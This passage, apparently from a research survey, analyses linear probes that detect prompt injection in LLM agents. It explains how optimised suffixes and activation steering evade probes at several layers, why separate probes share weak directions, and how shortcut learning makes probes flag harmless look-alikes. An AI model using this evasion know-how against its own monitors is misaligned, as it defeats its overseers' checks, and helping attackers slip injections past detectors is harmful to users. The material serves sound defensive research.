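So far we have assumed that the attacker can set the vector d freely, but someone who writes an email can choose only its tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, a very large but finite set of points in a continuous space.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines activation steering, in which researchers add a vector directly to a model's activations. It proves that, under mild assumptions about the model, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activation. For any given prompt, the squared distance between the activation it produces and the steered one is a smooth function of the model's weights. This function is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights. The possible prompts are countable, so these sets are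 still negligible when combined.

On three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, a search for prompts that matched given activations recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. Another experiment placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

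This gap gives a defender only limited reassurance. The proof rules out a prompt producing one exact activation, but an attacker can evade a probe with any activation on the harmless side of a flat boundary, which is half of the space. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. Their experiment with examples also illustrates how text can produce the same outcome in another way.

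Still, an attack on activations can work where a text attack fails. Mishra and colleagues compared the two on a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist disturbances in its activations. Steering the activations overcame refusals on 91% of harmful requests, while a simple text attack succeeded on none. On the ordinary version, the rates were 99% and 93%. The study tested refusals rather than probes, and a better text attack might have done more, but the results show why a vulnerability in activation space needs a separate test with text.

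Theory gives only a partial limit on what added text can do. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) proves that, for a single attention layer, no choice of k added tokens can produce an output if a certain component of that output is longer than kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights and the existing text. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) points out that this limit rises in proportion to k, so longer additions leave fewer outputs provably unreachable. Because the theorem covers only one attention layer, it doesn't show whether a drop of 6 is possible in a model with dozens of layers. Rahman and Alouani answered that question for TaskTracker by experiment, when their suffixes evaded its probes.

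### When the average shift dominates

The same suffix does not produce the same d in every document, because attention mixes it with different surrounding text. For attack number i, write the actual change as

dᵢ = d̄ + eᵢ,

where d̄ is the average change over all attacks and eᵢ is the remainder for that attack. The score changes by w·d̄ + w·eᵢ. Only d̄ acts as a universal shift, while the remainder helps the attacker on some inputs and hurts on others.

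Let D be the average drop, μ the mean margin, σ the standard deviation of the margins and τ the standard deviation of w·eᵢ. If both spreads follow bell curves and are unrelated, the share of attacks missed is

Φ((D − μ)/√(σ² + τ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. In the earlier example, with μ = 4, σ = 1 and an average drop of 6, a remainder with τ = 1 reduces the share missed from 97.7% to 92.1%. With τ = 3 it falls to 73.6%. The average dominates when D exceeds μ by at least about twice the combined spread √(σ² + τ²).

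The attack can still work when the remainder is much longer than the average shift, because only the remainder's component along w affects the score. Suppose that d̄ has length 10 and lowers scores by 6, while each remainder has length 100 and points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Each individual change would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the average, so the two would look almost unrelated. Yet τ would be only 1.6, and the probe would miss about 86% of the attacks. But real remainders are unlikely to be random. Training fits w to differences between texts, so differences between documents may well affect the score more than this calculation assumes.

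Measurements from related settings suggest that individual changes vary greatly in how well they agree. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B-chat's activations after two opposite answers to each question in 36 sets about a model's behaviour. In the sets that responded best to steering, the individual differences pointed roughly the same way as their average. In the sets that responded worst, the differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average.

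When Braun and colleagues added the average difference to the activations, about a third of the samples moved away from the intended answer. Adding one vector changes the score of a linear probe reading those activations by the same amount on every sample. The uneven effect on the answers comes from the model's later, non-linear layers. A shift that affects a probe uniformly may therefore affect the model's behaviour erratically, which matters to an attacker who also needs the planted instruction to work.

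Typing errors can move an activation far without ruining a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a single typo rotated the activation at the edited token by 43° to 56° on average in three models but barely changed its length. The effect faded to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. They then made about three small edits per message, mostly near the end, and tested a linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

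That is a serious loss for harmless-looking edits, but much smaller than the near-total failure that an optimised suffix caused in TaskTracker. The difference would make sense if typos move activations mostly perpendicular to w rather than opposite to it, although the two tests used different models and probes. David and colleagues leave open whether the shifts from typos share a common direction.

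*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides the closest evidence that one suffix can have a similar effect on many inputs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat normally refused and appended a suffix known to overcome its refusals. They then measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with a direction associated with refusal. The suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and it measured a direction for refusal rather than prompt injection.

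It also suggests a way in which the remainder could help the attacker. The attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Attention forms a weighted average, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for everything else. As a simple model, suppose that the suffix replaces a share a of the activation with a fixed vector c:

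h′ = (1 − a)h + ac.

The new score is then (1 − a) times the old score plus a times the score of c, so high scores fall furthest and the spread between inputs shrinks. If a = 0.8 and c scores −2, attack scores with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 end up with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.2, and the probe misses practically all the attacks. If every score instead fell by the average drop of 4.8, the probe would miss only 79% of them.

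### What normalisation changes

Simple addition also leaves out the model's normalisation layers. Most current language models rescale the activation vector to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each number by a learned constant. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers first, then does the same.

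Most injection probes read the residual stream before rescaling, so rescaling doesn't affect them and the formula s + w·d remains exact. The formula also holds with fixed preprocessing. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that projects the activation onto selected directions and standardises the result before applying its final weights. If the constants stay fixed after training, all these steps combine into a single linear formula.

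A probe that reads the rescaled vector responds differently because its score, leaving aside the learned constants, depends only on the direction of h + d. The same d therefore has unequal effects on different inputs. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns it by about 27° if the activation has length 20, but by less than 6° if it has length 100. If the activation keeps a fixed length R and turns through an angle θ, the score also changes by at most 2R sin(θ/2) for a weight vector of length 1, according to David and colleagues' formula.

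The ceiling does not necessarily protect the probe. If b = 0, the rescaled score is w·(h + d) divided by a positive number, so rescaling changes neither the score's sign nor the verdict. If b is not zero, the drop needed to change the verdict depends on the length of the activation.

Normalisation matters more when the shift begins several layers before the probe. Each layer in between applies non-linear operations to a rescaled copy of the shifted activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A constant shift at layer 7 will therefore usually become a different vector for each input by layer 23.

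## Why do probes at different layers fail together?

A shift that lowers one probe's score need not lower another's. If two probes have perpendicular normal vectors, moving an activation directly opposite the first vector leaves the second probe's score unchanged. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) gives an example in which two linear classifiers separate the same data perfectly, yet the most direct shift against either one changes none of the other's classifications. The way a single probe computes its score therefore cannot explain why one suffix defeated five probes.

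### Several probes on one activation

The geometry is simplest when all the probes read the same activation. If a is the average activation over attacks and c is the average over clean texts, then a probe with weights w and bias b that scores attacks above clean texts on average satisfies w·a + b > w·c + b, so w·(a − c) > 0. Adding c − a to an activation therefore lowers that probe's score. This is true of every probe that scores attacks higher on average, whatever its weights, so the same direction lowers all of their scores. Adding c − a to every attack's activation moves the attack average to c, so every linear probe that reads the activation then gives attacks the same average score as clean texts.

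If the two averages are the activations of the two emails from the earlier example, (1.5, 0.4, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), the shift is (−1.2, 0.5, −0.6). It lowers the first email's score on the original probe, which has weights (2, −1, 0.5), from 2 to −1.2. A second probe has quite different weights, (1, 0, 3), and b = −2, but the same shift lowers the email's score on it from 1.9 to −1.1.

Charles and colleagues prove a stronger result for probes that classify every example in a training set correctly, showing that one direction works against all such probes on every attack in the set. This direction comes from the linear classifier with the widest possible margin, whose normal vector is proportional to a weighted average of the attacks minus a weighted average of the clean texts. An error-free probe gives every attack a positive score and every clean text a negative one, so it also scores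 the first average above the second, and the earlier argument applies.

Training probes on separate data does not remove the shared direction. Suppose we train two probes on independent samples of n examples each, and each probe correctly and confidently classifies all but a fraction ρ of its own sample. If the weights and activations stay within fixed bounds, then with probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction works against both probes on roughly a fraction 1 − 2ρ of each sample, minus terms that shrink as n grows. With ρ = 5%, that is about 90% of each sample when n is large. A secret probe trained on fresh data from the same source is therefore likely to share a weakness with the public one.

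An attacker can estimate the two averages from their own examples, without knowing any probe's weights. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried this on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. They computed the difference between the two average images and used it to shift each image a fixed distance towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

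The length of such a shift depends on how closely each probe's normal vector aligns with the difference between the averages. If every normal has length 1 and a cosine of at least q with that difference, a shift of length m/q lowers every score by at least m, however many probes there are. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.85 across one model's 28 layers, for probes that separate reasoning from memorisation. At that value, the common shift is 1.18 times as long as the shortest shift that lowers a single probe's score by the same amount. The linear digit classifier had a cosine of 0.55, which gives a factor of 1.82.

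### How much further the attacker must go

Gordan's theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives the exact condition for a common direction. For normal vectors w₁, …, w_K, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some shift d lowers every score, so that w_k·d < 0 for every k.
- Some numbers λ₁, …, λ_K, none of them negative and not all zero, satisfy λ₁w₁ + … + λ_Kw_K = 0.

A shift d that lowers every probe's score and weights λ_k that average the normals w_k to zero cannot both exist, because the weighted sum of the changes w_k·d would then be both negative and zero. But one of them must exist. Let v be the shortest weighted average of the normals. If v is zero, its weights are the λ's. If v is not zero, then w_k·v is at least |v|² for every k, since otherwise moving v slightly towards w_k would shorten it. The shift −v therefore lowers every score.

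A single direction can defeat two probes unless their normals are exactly opposite. Three probes can lack a shared direction of this kind if their normals lie in a plane at 120° to each other. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe this kind of arrangement as ideal for groups of image classifiers and call it the diversity condition.

Detectors that read the same activation can't all be useful if a weighted sum of their normals is zero. The same weighted sum of their scores would then be constant, so it would have the same value for an attack as for a clean text. At least one of the probes would therefore score attacks no higher than clean texts on average.

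A common direction can still be inefficient. Suppose that K normals have length 1, that every pair has cosine r, and that the attacker must lower each score by m. By symmetry, the shortest weighted average of the normals is their plain average v, and

|v|² = (K + K(K − 1)r)/K² = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

A shift d that lowers every score by at least m also lowers their average by at least m. The average changes by v·d, so d must have length at least m/|v|. A shift of exactly this length, directly against v, is enough, because w_k·v = |v|² for every k. The shortest common shift therefore has length

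m·√(K/(1 + (K − 1)r)).

| Number of probes | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41m | 1.15m | 1.03m |
| 5 | 2.24m | 1.29m | 1.04m |
| 20 | 4.47m | 1.38m | 1.05m |

Fooling five perpendicular probes takes a shift 2.24 times as long as fooling one. By comparison, a random shift in 4,096 dimensions must typically be 64 times as long as the shortest shift that fools a single probe. When the cosines between probes are positive, adding more probes soon makes little difference, because the required shift never exceeds m/√r, where m is the length needed to fool one probe and r is the cosine between each pair. A majority vote of five offers even less protection, since the attacker needs to fool only three. That takes a shift of 1.73m if the probes are perpendicular and 1.22m if r = 0.5.

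The required shift would grow much faster if the cosines were negative. Five probes with r = −0.2 would require a shift of 5m, and at r = −0.25 no single shift would defeat all five. But probes trained to detect the same thing are unlikely to have normals that point away from each other.

Adam and Speciel measure the protection differently, by the share of all directions that lower every model's score. For K independently trained models, they expect a share of about 1 in 2^K, or 1 in 32 for five models, because the models' gradients are roughly perpendicular. This figure is of little use for judging protection against an attacker who knows the weights and doesn't choose directions at random.

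The formula assumes that probes have equal margins and equal cosines, but real probes don't. A factor of 2.24 could also matter if text can barely move an activation far enough to evade one probe.

### Tracing each score back to the text

Probes at layers 7 and 23 read different vectors, so their normals describe shifts of different vectors. But both vectors are computed from the same text. Concatenating the input embeddings of the suffix's tokens gives one long vector e, which contains 81,920 numbers for 20 tokens in Llama-3 8B. The activation at every later layer depends on e, and so does every probe's score.

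Let J_k be the matrix of derivatives of the activation that probe k reads with respect to e. A small change δ in the embeddings changes the activation by about J_kδ and the score by about

w_k·(J_kδ) = g_k·δ, where g_k = J_kᵀw_k.

The vector g_k is the gradient of probe k's output with respect to the input embeddings. Five probes at five layers therefore give five vectors in the same space, so Gordan's theorem applies to them as it did to the normals. The length formula also applies once we divide each margin by the length of the corresponding gradient.

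Five gradients in 81,920 dimensions will almost never satisfy the zero-sum condition by accident, so some small change in the embeddings lowers all five scores, even if the gradients are perpendicular. However, it may be impossible to produce that change with real tokens.

Deleting the planted instruction lowers every working probe's score, but the attacker needs a change that lowers the scores and leaves the instruction effective. The geometry doesn't determine whether such a change exists.

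The angle between two probes' raw normals can be misleading when the probes read different layers. Suppose activations have two numbers and the layers between the probes rotate every vector 90° counterclockwise. The early probe has the normal (1, 0) and the late one (0, 1). These normals are perpendicular, but a shift of (−1, 0) at the early layer becomes (0, −1) at the late layer and lowers both scores by 1, because the two scores have the same gradient with respect to the early activations.

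Measurements suggest that the direction for a property does change across layers in real models, though not always. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that vectors for the same property were nearly perpendicular when they came from distant layers. One exception was a vector for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

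*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 between three steering vectors from layers 12 to 41 of Gemma-3 12B. Random vectors of the same dimension typically have cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero. The steering vectors showed no consistent alignment across layers in smaller models, and one pair in Gemma-3 4B had a cosine similarity of −0.84.

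The residual stream gives the traced-back gradients a reason to agree. Because a layer only adds a correction to its input, the derivative of its output with respect to that input is I + F, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) sets out. The identity matrix I copies the input, and F is the derivative of the correction. From layer 7 to layer 15 the derivatives multiply:

(I + F₁₄)(I + F₁₃)…(I + F₇) = I + F₇ + … + F₁₄ + products of the F's.

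The first term carries a shift at layer 7 unchanged to layer 15, and the rest describes how the layers in between respond to that shift.

TaskTracker reads the last token of a template that follows the document, so a suffix can affect that token only through attention. If attention in an early layer adds a shift to the token's vector, the shift stays in the running sum that the probes read at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, unless a later layer cancels it. If the later layers added nothing in response to it, all four probes would receive the same shift and their normals could be compared directly.

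An attacker can also affect later probes without affecting earlier ones. For example, attention in layer 20 can add a shift that affects the probes at layers 23 and 31 but not those at 7 and 15. The shifts at different probes are more alike when the part copied from earlier layers is large relative to these later additions.

A tool called the Jacobian lens could be adapted to measure that balance. It averages the derivatives between two layers over many texts, so that each direction at the later layer corresponds to one fixed direction at the earlier layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the calculation for directions that stand for words. The same calculation, applied to the normals of injection probes, would estimate whether one shift at layer 7 lowers the later probes' scores across many documents.

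### Shared weaknesses in image classifiers

Researchers have studied shared failures most thoroughly in image classifiers, where an altered image that fools one model often fools another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this transfer to patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, so separately trained models learn many of the same fragile ones.

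To test the idea, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images would have looked mislabelled. When the wrong labels were random, new classifiers trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the labels of unaltered images.

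Ilyas and colleagues also trained five types of network on a version of this data made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that had learned most from the data. They mention a counterexample by another researcher, who constructed alterations that did not transfer and from which a classifier could not learn useful patterns.

TaskTracker's probes have more in common than these networks do. They were trained on the same examples and labels, and they read successive states of one model. They may also share the kind of shortcuts that Kale and Vishwanath describe. The probes therefore probably rely on some of the same fragile features, but nobody has identified such features in TaskTracker.

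Tramèr and colleagues measured how much two networks' weaknesses overlap. For a typical digit, they found about 44 perpendicular shifts that fooled one fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a second network. A random mixture of the shifts fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 shifts transferred.

These counts follow from the geometry of a single gradient. If shifts can be L times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, about L² mutually perpendicular shifts can each cross it, or about 25 if they are five times as long. Two successful attacks can therefore look unrelated. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five universal patterns for one image network, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. The suffixes that defeated the Phi-3 probes may likewise have moved activations in quite different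 directions.

Universal patterns also worked on networks they weren't fitted to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted one to the VGG-19 network, and it changed that network's labels for 77.8% of images. The same pattern changed five other networks' labels for 53.6% to 73.5% of images.

Attacks can completely fail to transfer between two classifiers that use different evidence. Tramèr and colleagues added a signal to two central pixels in images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this signal because neither pixel alone indicates the class, but a quadratic classifier can use it by multiplying the two pixel values. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the classifiers. Afterwards, small attacks still fooled each classifier but no longer transferred to the other. Fooling both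 required combining the two attacks.

A similar difference could arise between layers of a language model. Each probe is linear in the activation it reads, but that activation is a highly non-linear function of the text, so a late probe can use combinations of words that an early one cannot.

The closest match to TaskTracker's set-up is an image network with classifiers, called exits, at several depths. *NEO-KD* (2023) reports tests of a seven-exit network on images that all seven exits classified correctly. An attack aimed at the first exit fooled that exit on 81.6% of the images, but the second on only 29.4% and the seventh on 12.9%. Across all pairs of different exits, an attack on one fooled the other on an average of 23.7% of the images. Training all the exits to imitate the last one raised this average to 33.4%.

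An attack aimed at all seven exits together was far more damaging. The exits classified about 18% of images correctly on average, although the errors include images they would have misclassified anyway. Exits that share layers can therefore all fail under a joint attack, even though an attack on one of them transfers poorly. Rahman and Alouani aimed every suffix at all five of their probes, so their results don't show how well an attack on one probe transfers to the others.

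### Do the probes miss the same ordinary attacks?

The probes' mistakes on ordinary attacks offer a clue from before anyone attached a suffix. On Phi-3, the probes at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 missed 1.46%, 0.54%, 0.09% and 0.63% of the poisoned prompts. If these mistakes were independent, all four would miss the same prompt about 4 times in ten billion:

0.0146 × 0.0054 × 0.0009 × 0.0063 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

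Rahman and Alouani's figures imply a much higher rate. The four probes gave the same verdict on 97.80% of the poisoned prompts and were all correct on 97.78%, so all four missed 0.02%, or about six of the 31,134 prompts. Because the percentages are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from three to nine, but even three would be more than 200,000 times as many as independence predicts.

However, the four miss rates add up to 2.72%, and 2.22% of the prompts were missed by at least one probe, so roughly 80% to 90% of the missed prompts got past only one of the four. Running several probes therefore helps against ordinary attacks, though much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

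Shared mistakes do not prove that the probes share an adversarial direction, because a few prompts may be hard for any detector, perhaps because the planted task resembles ordinary prose. Probes can also make different mistakes on ordinary text and still fail together against an adversarial suffix.

The results with the suffix don't prove it either, because probes that each miss nearly every attack will mostly miss the same ones, even if their errors are independent. If four probes each missed 98.8% of attacks independently, all four would miss about 95.3% of them, which is almost exactly the rate at which the suffix got past Phi-3's last four probes.

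Cosines between the normals or the traced-back gradients would give more direct evidence, but Rahman and Alouani report neither. The shared direction is therefore an inference from geometry and from studies of other classifiers. These cosines are not hard to compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions that five kinds of probe found for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, though within one layer for each behaviour rather than across layers.

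### Other explanations

Alternatively, the suffix may contain separate solutions for separate probes. Some of its tokens might lower the score at layer 7 and others the score at layer 31, with little overlap. The joint fitting, the weak transfer between exits in *NEO-KD*, and the combined attack on the digit classifiers all make this plausible. If so, a probe the attacker had not seen might still catch the suffix.

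Another possibility is that the suffix pushes activations far outside the range of the training examples. A linear probe still scores these activations, but nothing in its training makes the scores meaningful. If each probe's result were an independent coin toss, all five would classify the input as clean only about once in 32 tries. But an attacker can optimise the suffix to produce that outcome.

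When Rahman and Alouani retrained the probes on examples with suffixes, the new probes caught most attacks that carried unfamiliar ones. Retraining could not have achieved this if the suffixes had moved the attacks' activations in among the clean ones. The suffixes must have moved them somewhere else that the original probes also classed as clean, so a simple shift from the attack average to the clean average cannot fully explain the failures. A shared direction may still have carried the activations there.

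The suffix might also stop the model from registering the planted instruction. The scores would then correctly fall at every layer, because the model would no longer be preparing to carry out a second task. Phi-3's derailed replies give this explanation some support, although one of them contained a squaring function, which suggests that the planted request still had some influence. The explanation fits Llama-3 less well, because it still answered some of the planted requests.

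A model can also follow an injected instruction without representing it as an attack. Gupta and Tembey tested a detector based on J-Lens, which translates activations into words the model may be about to use. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the detector separated failed attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.788, but scored only 0.519 on successful attacks, which is close to chance. A second detector, which measured how far attention had moved away from the user's task, did better on successful attacks (0.887) than on failed ones (0.636). A suffix could therefore suppress the signals a probe relies on while the model still follows the injected instruction.

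To separate these explanations, a researcher could fit a suffix to one probe at a time, record the scores of the other four, and check whether the model still carries out the planted task. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Scores of the other four probes | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Fall together | Can still work |
| Separate solutions | Barely change | Can still work |
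| Activations outside the training range | Rise or fall unpredictably | May or may not work |
| Instruction no longer registered | Fall together | Stops working |

The probes' scores alone cannot distinguish a shared direction from an instruction that the model has stopped registering, so the test also needs the model's replies. More than one explanation may be correct, and the answer may differ between Phi-3 and Llama-3.

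The cosine similarities between the probes' traced-back gradients would show how much of the failure a shared direction can explain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) proposed this measure for groups of image classifiers, reasoning that when gradients align, the same change can harm several models. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients predicted almost perfectly how well attacks transferred between different defences for an image classifier.

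A probe's gradient describes how its score responds to small changes, but adding a suffix is a large change. A defender can instead add thousands of random, harmless endings to the same documents, record how each probe's score changes, and compute the correlation between two probes' changes. This correlation measures how closely the two scores move together under changes that text can produce. For small random changes that favour no direction, it would equal the cosine between the two probes' gradients.

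## What do injection probes learn besides the injection?

Training gives weight to any feature that distinguishes the attacks from the harmless texts, even one unrelated to the injection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For example, if every planted instruction in the training data comes in a conspicuous box, a probe can score well by detecting boxes.

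Logistic regression cannot separate the box from the planted request if the two always occur together. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains a planted request, the second is 1 if it contains a box, and each is otherwise 0. Attacks in the training data then have the activation (1, 1) and harmless texts have (0, 0). Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal, and the probe might end up with w = (4, 4) and b = −4. It scores attacks at 4 and harmless texts at −4. But a harmless notice in a box, (0, 1), and a planted request without a box, (1, 0), both score 0, which is exactly the threshold.

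### Passing the test without the model

Kale and Vishwanath looked for shortcuts in probes trained on AgentDojo using Dong and colleagues' method. They used six open models from four families: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Nemotron models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. They ran each model about 23,000 times across AgentDojo's four simulated applications.

The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads an injection. In what the paper calls the standard evaluation, the negatives are the other moments of the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

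To see how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers about the conversation, with no access to the model's activations. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs together. This baseline reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A high score in this evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

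Dong and colleagues argue that larger training sets reduce reliance on shortcuts. The gap between the probe's AUROC on training data and on held-out data narrowed as they added examples, and their Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965 on data from two other agent benchmarks. But a held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well on the held-out data. In every AgentDojo application, for example, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually lengthen the tool output. A probe trained in English also reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo, but the translation kept the structure of the conversations, so a shortcut based on position would still have worked.

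### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath then compared attacks with other texts at the same moment of the same task. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains a planted request to send money to the attacker's account. The request sits in a marked block, addressed to the agent and signed in the user's name. The researchers compared this attack with four variants:

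- The *clean twin* is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection.
- The *harmless look-alike* keeps the marked block but fills it with a notice, for example that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The *harmless instruction* is an ordinary sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The *plain-text attack* keeps the planted request but drops the block around it.

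A good detector would flag only the original attack and the plain-text attack. The twins are close matches. For four of the models, the researchers replayed clean runs with the injection inserted, and 85% to 89% of the resulting prompts matched the attacked ones token for token.

At the default threshold of p = 0.5, the standard probes flagged most of the harmless variants. In familiar applications, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions across the six models.

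These probes had still learned something about injections. They ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven-number baseline. The baseline stays above chance because the injection makes the text longer, so length may also account for part of the probes' 0.87.

### Training with matched negatives

To correct this, Kale and Vishwanath changed the training data. For each attack in the marked-block format, they added two matched negatives, its clean counterpart and a harmless look-alike, which share the attack's position or formatting but not its request. They also added the remaining moments from clean runs as negatives and the plain-text attacks as positives.

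In the two-number example, this means adding (0, 1) as a harmless text and (1, 0) as an attack. The weights (4, 4) no longer fit the data. A probe with w = (8, 0) and b = −4 classifies all four kinds of text correctly with a margin of 4, and the box has no effect on its output.

The new probes also used a different version of logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. To separate its effect from that of the data, the researchers trained the new classifier on the standard data as well. These are the medians in familiar applications at the default threshold:

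| Probe | AUROC, attacks against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

With the same classifier, training on the new data cut the share of twins flagged from 59% to 17% and the share of look-alikes flagged from 95% to 11%, while detection of plain-text attacks barely fell. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell, from 81% to 33%, although none of the probes had been trained on such instructions.

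Training on twins corrects a different shortcut than training on look-alikes. In a further comparison with all classifiers on the same layer, adding only twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. With only look-alikes added, the probe flagged 12% of look-alikes and 37% of twins. Matching the timing also matters, since the probe still flagged 45% of twins when the researchers added the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations.

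The correction carries over only partly to other formats. AgentDojo's attacks come in six templates, and the training look-alikes used one. In familiar applications, the new probe flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two of the other templates, compared with 92% for the same classifier on standard data and 11% for the new probe on the format it had trained on.

AgentDojo also uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so a probe could detect the account rather than the request. Kale and Vishwanath did not test fresh accounts within an application, but their tests in new applications provide a partial check.

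### New applications and the choice of threshold

For these tests, the researchers trained each probe on two of the four applications and tested it on the other two. The probe with matched negatives flagged only 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe. But it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

The new probe recognised plain-text attacks at least as well as the standard probe, ranking them above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.78. Its scores were lower overall in the new applications, so a threshold of 0.5 was too high.

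An operator can instead set the threshold from ordinary traffic. Kale and Vishwanath tried two such thresholds, which flag 1% of normal tool outputs in either the training applications or the application under test. The table gives the median share of successful attacks flagged, meaning attacks that the agent had carried out:

| Threshold | Familiar, standard | Familiar, matched | New, standard | New, matched |
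|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (p = 0.5) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| 1% of normal outputs in training applications | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| 1% of normal outputs in test application | 86% | 94% | 87% | 74% |

The standard probe looks best at the default threshold, but in familiar applications it would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 for the probe with matched negatives. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours instead of 21.

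With the threshold set on the training applications, the two probes have about the same false-positive rate in familiar applications, but the new one catches more attacks. Most of that gain comes from the classifier, which catches 91% of successful attacks even when trained on the standard data.

The standard probe does better in new applications when its threshold comes from the test application. The researchers explain that this strict threshold is above the scores of most clean twins but below those of most successful attacks. The probe still relies on the shortcut, but the threshold hides much of the effect. The case for matched negatives is strongest when an operator cannot collect normal traffic from a new application before setting the threshold.

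The benefit of matched negatives in new applications also depends on the model. When the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. For four of the six models, the agent had obeyed far fewer of the attacks the new probe missed than of those it caught.

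### Shortcuts in other detectors

An agent that reads screenshots shows a similar pattern. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80 recorded web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark and held out 20 for testing. One attack added a banner with a planted instruction to the screenshot. A linear probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

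The researchers then replaced the banner's words with gibberish, keeping its position, font and colour. The same probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots equally well, with an AUROC of 0.998. Its AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance, when separating malicious banners from gibberish. With 20 examples of each, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

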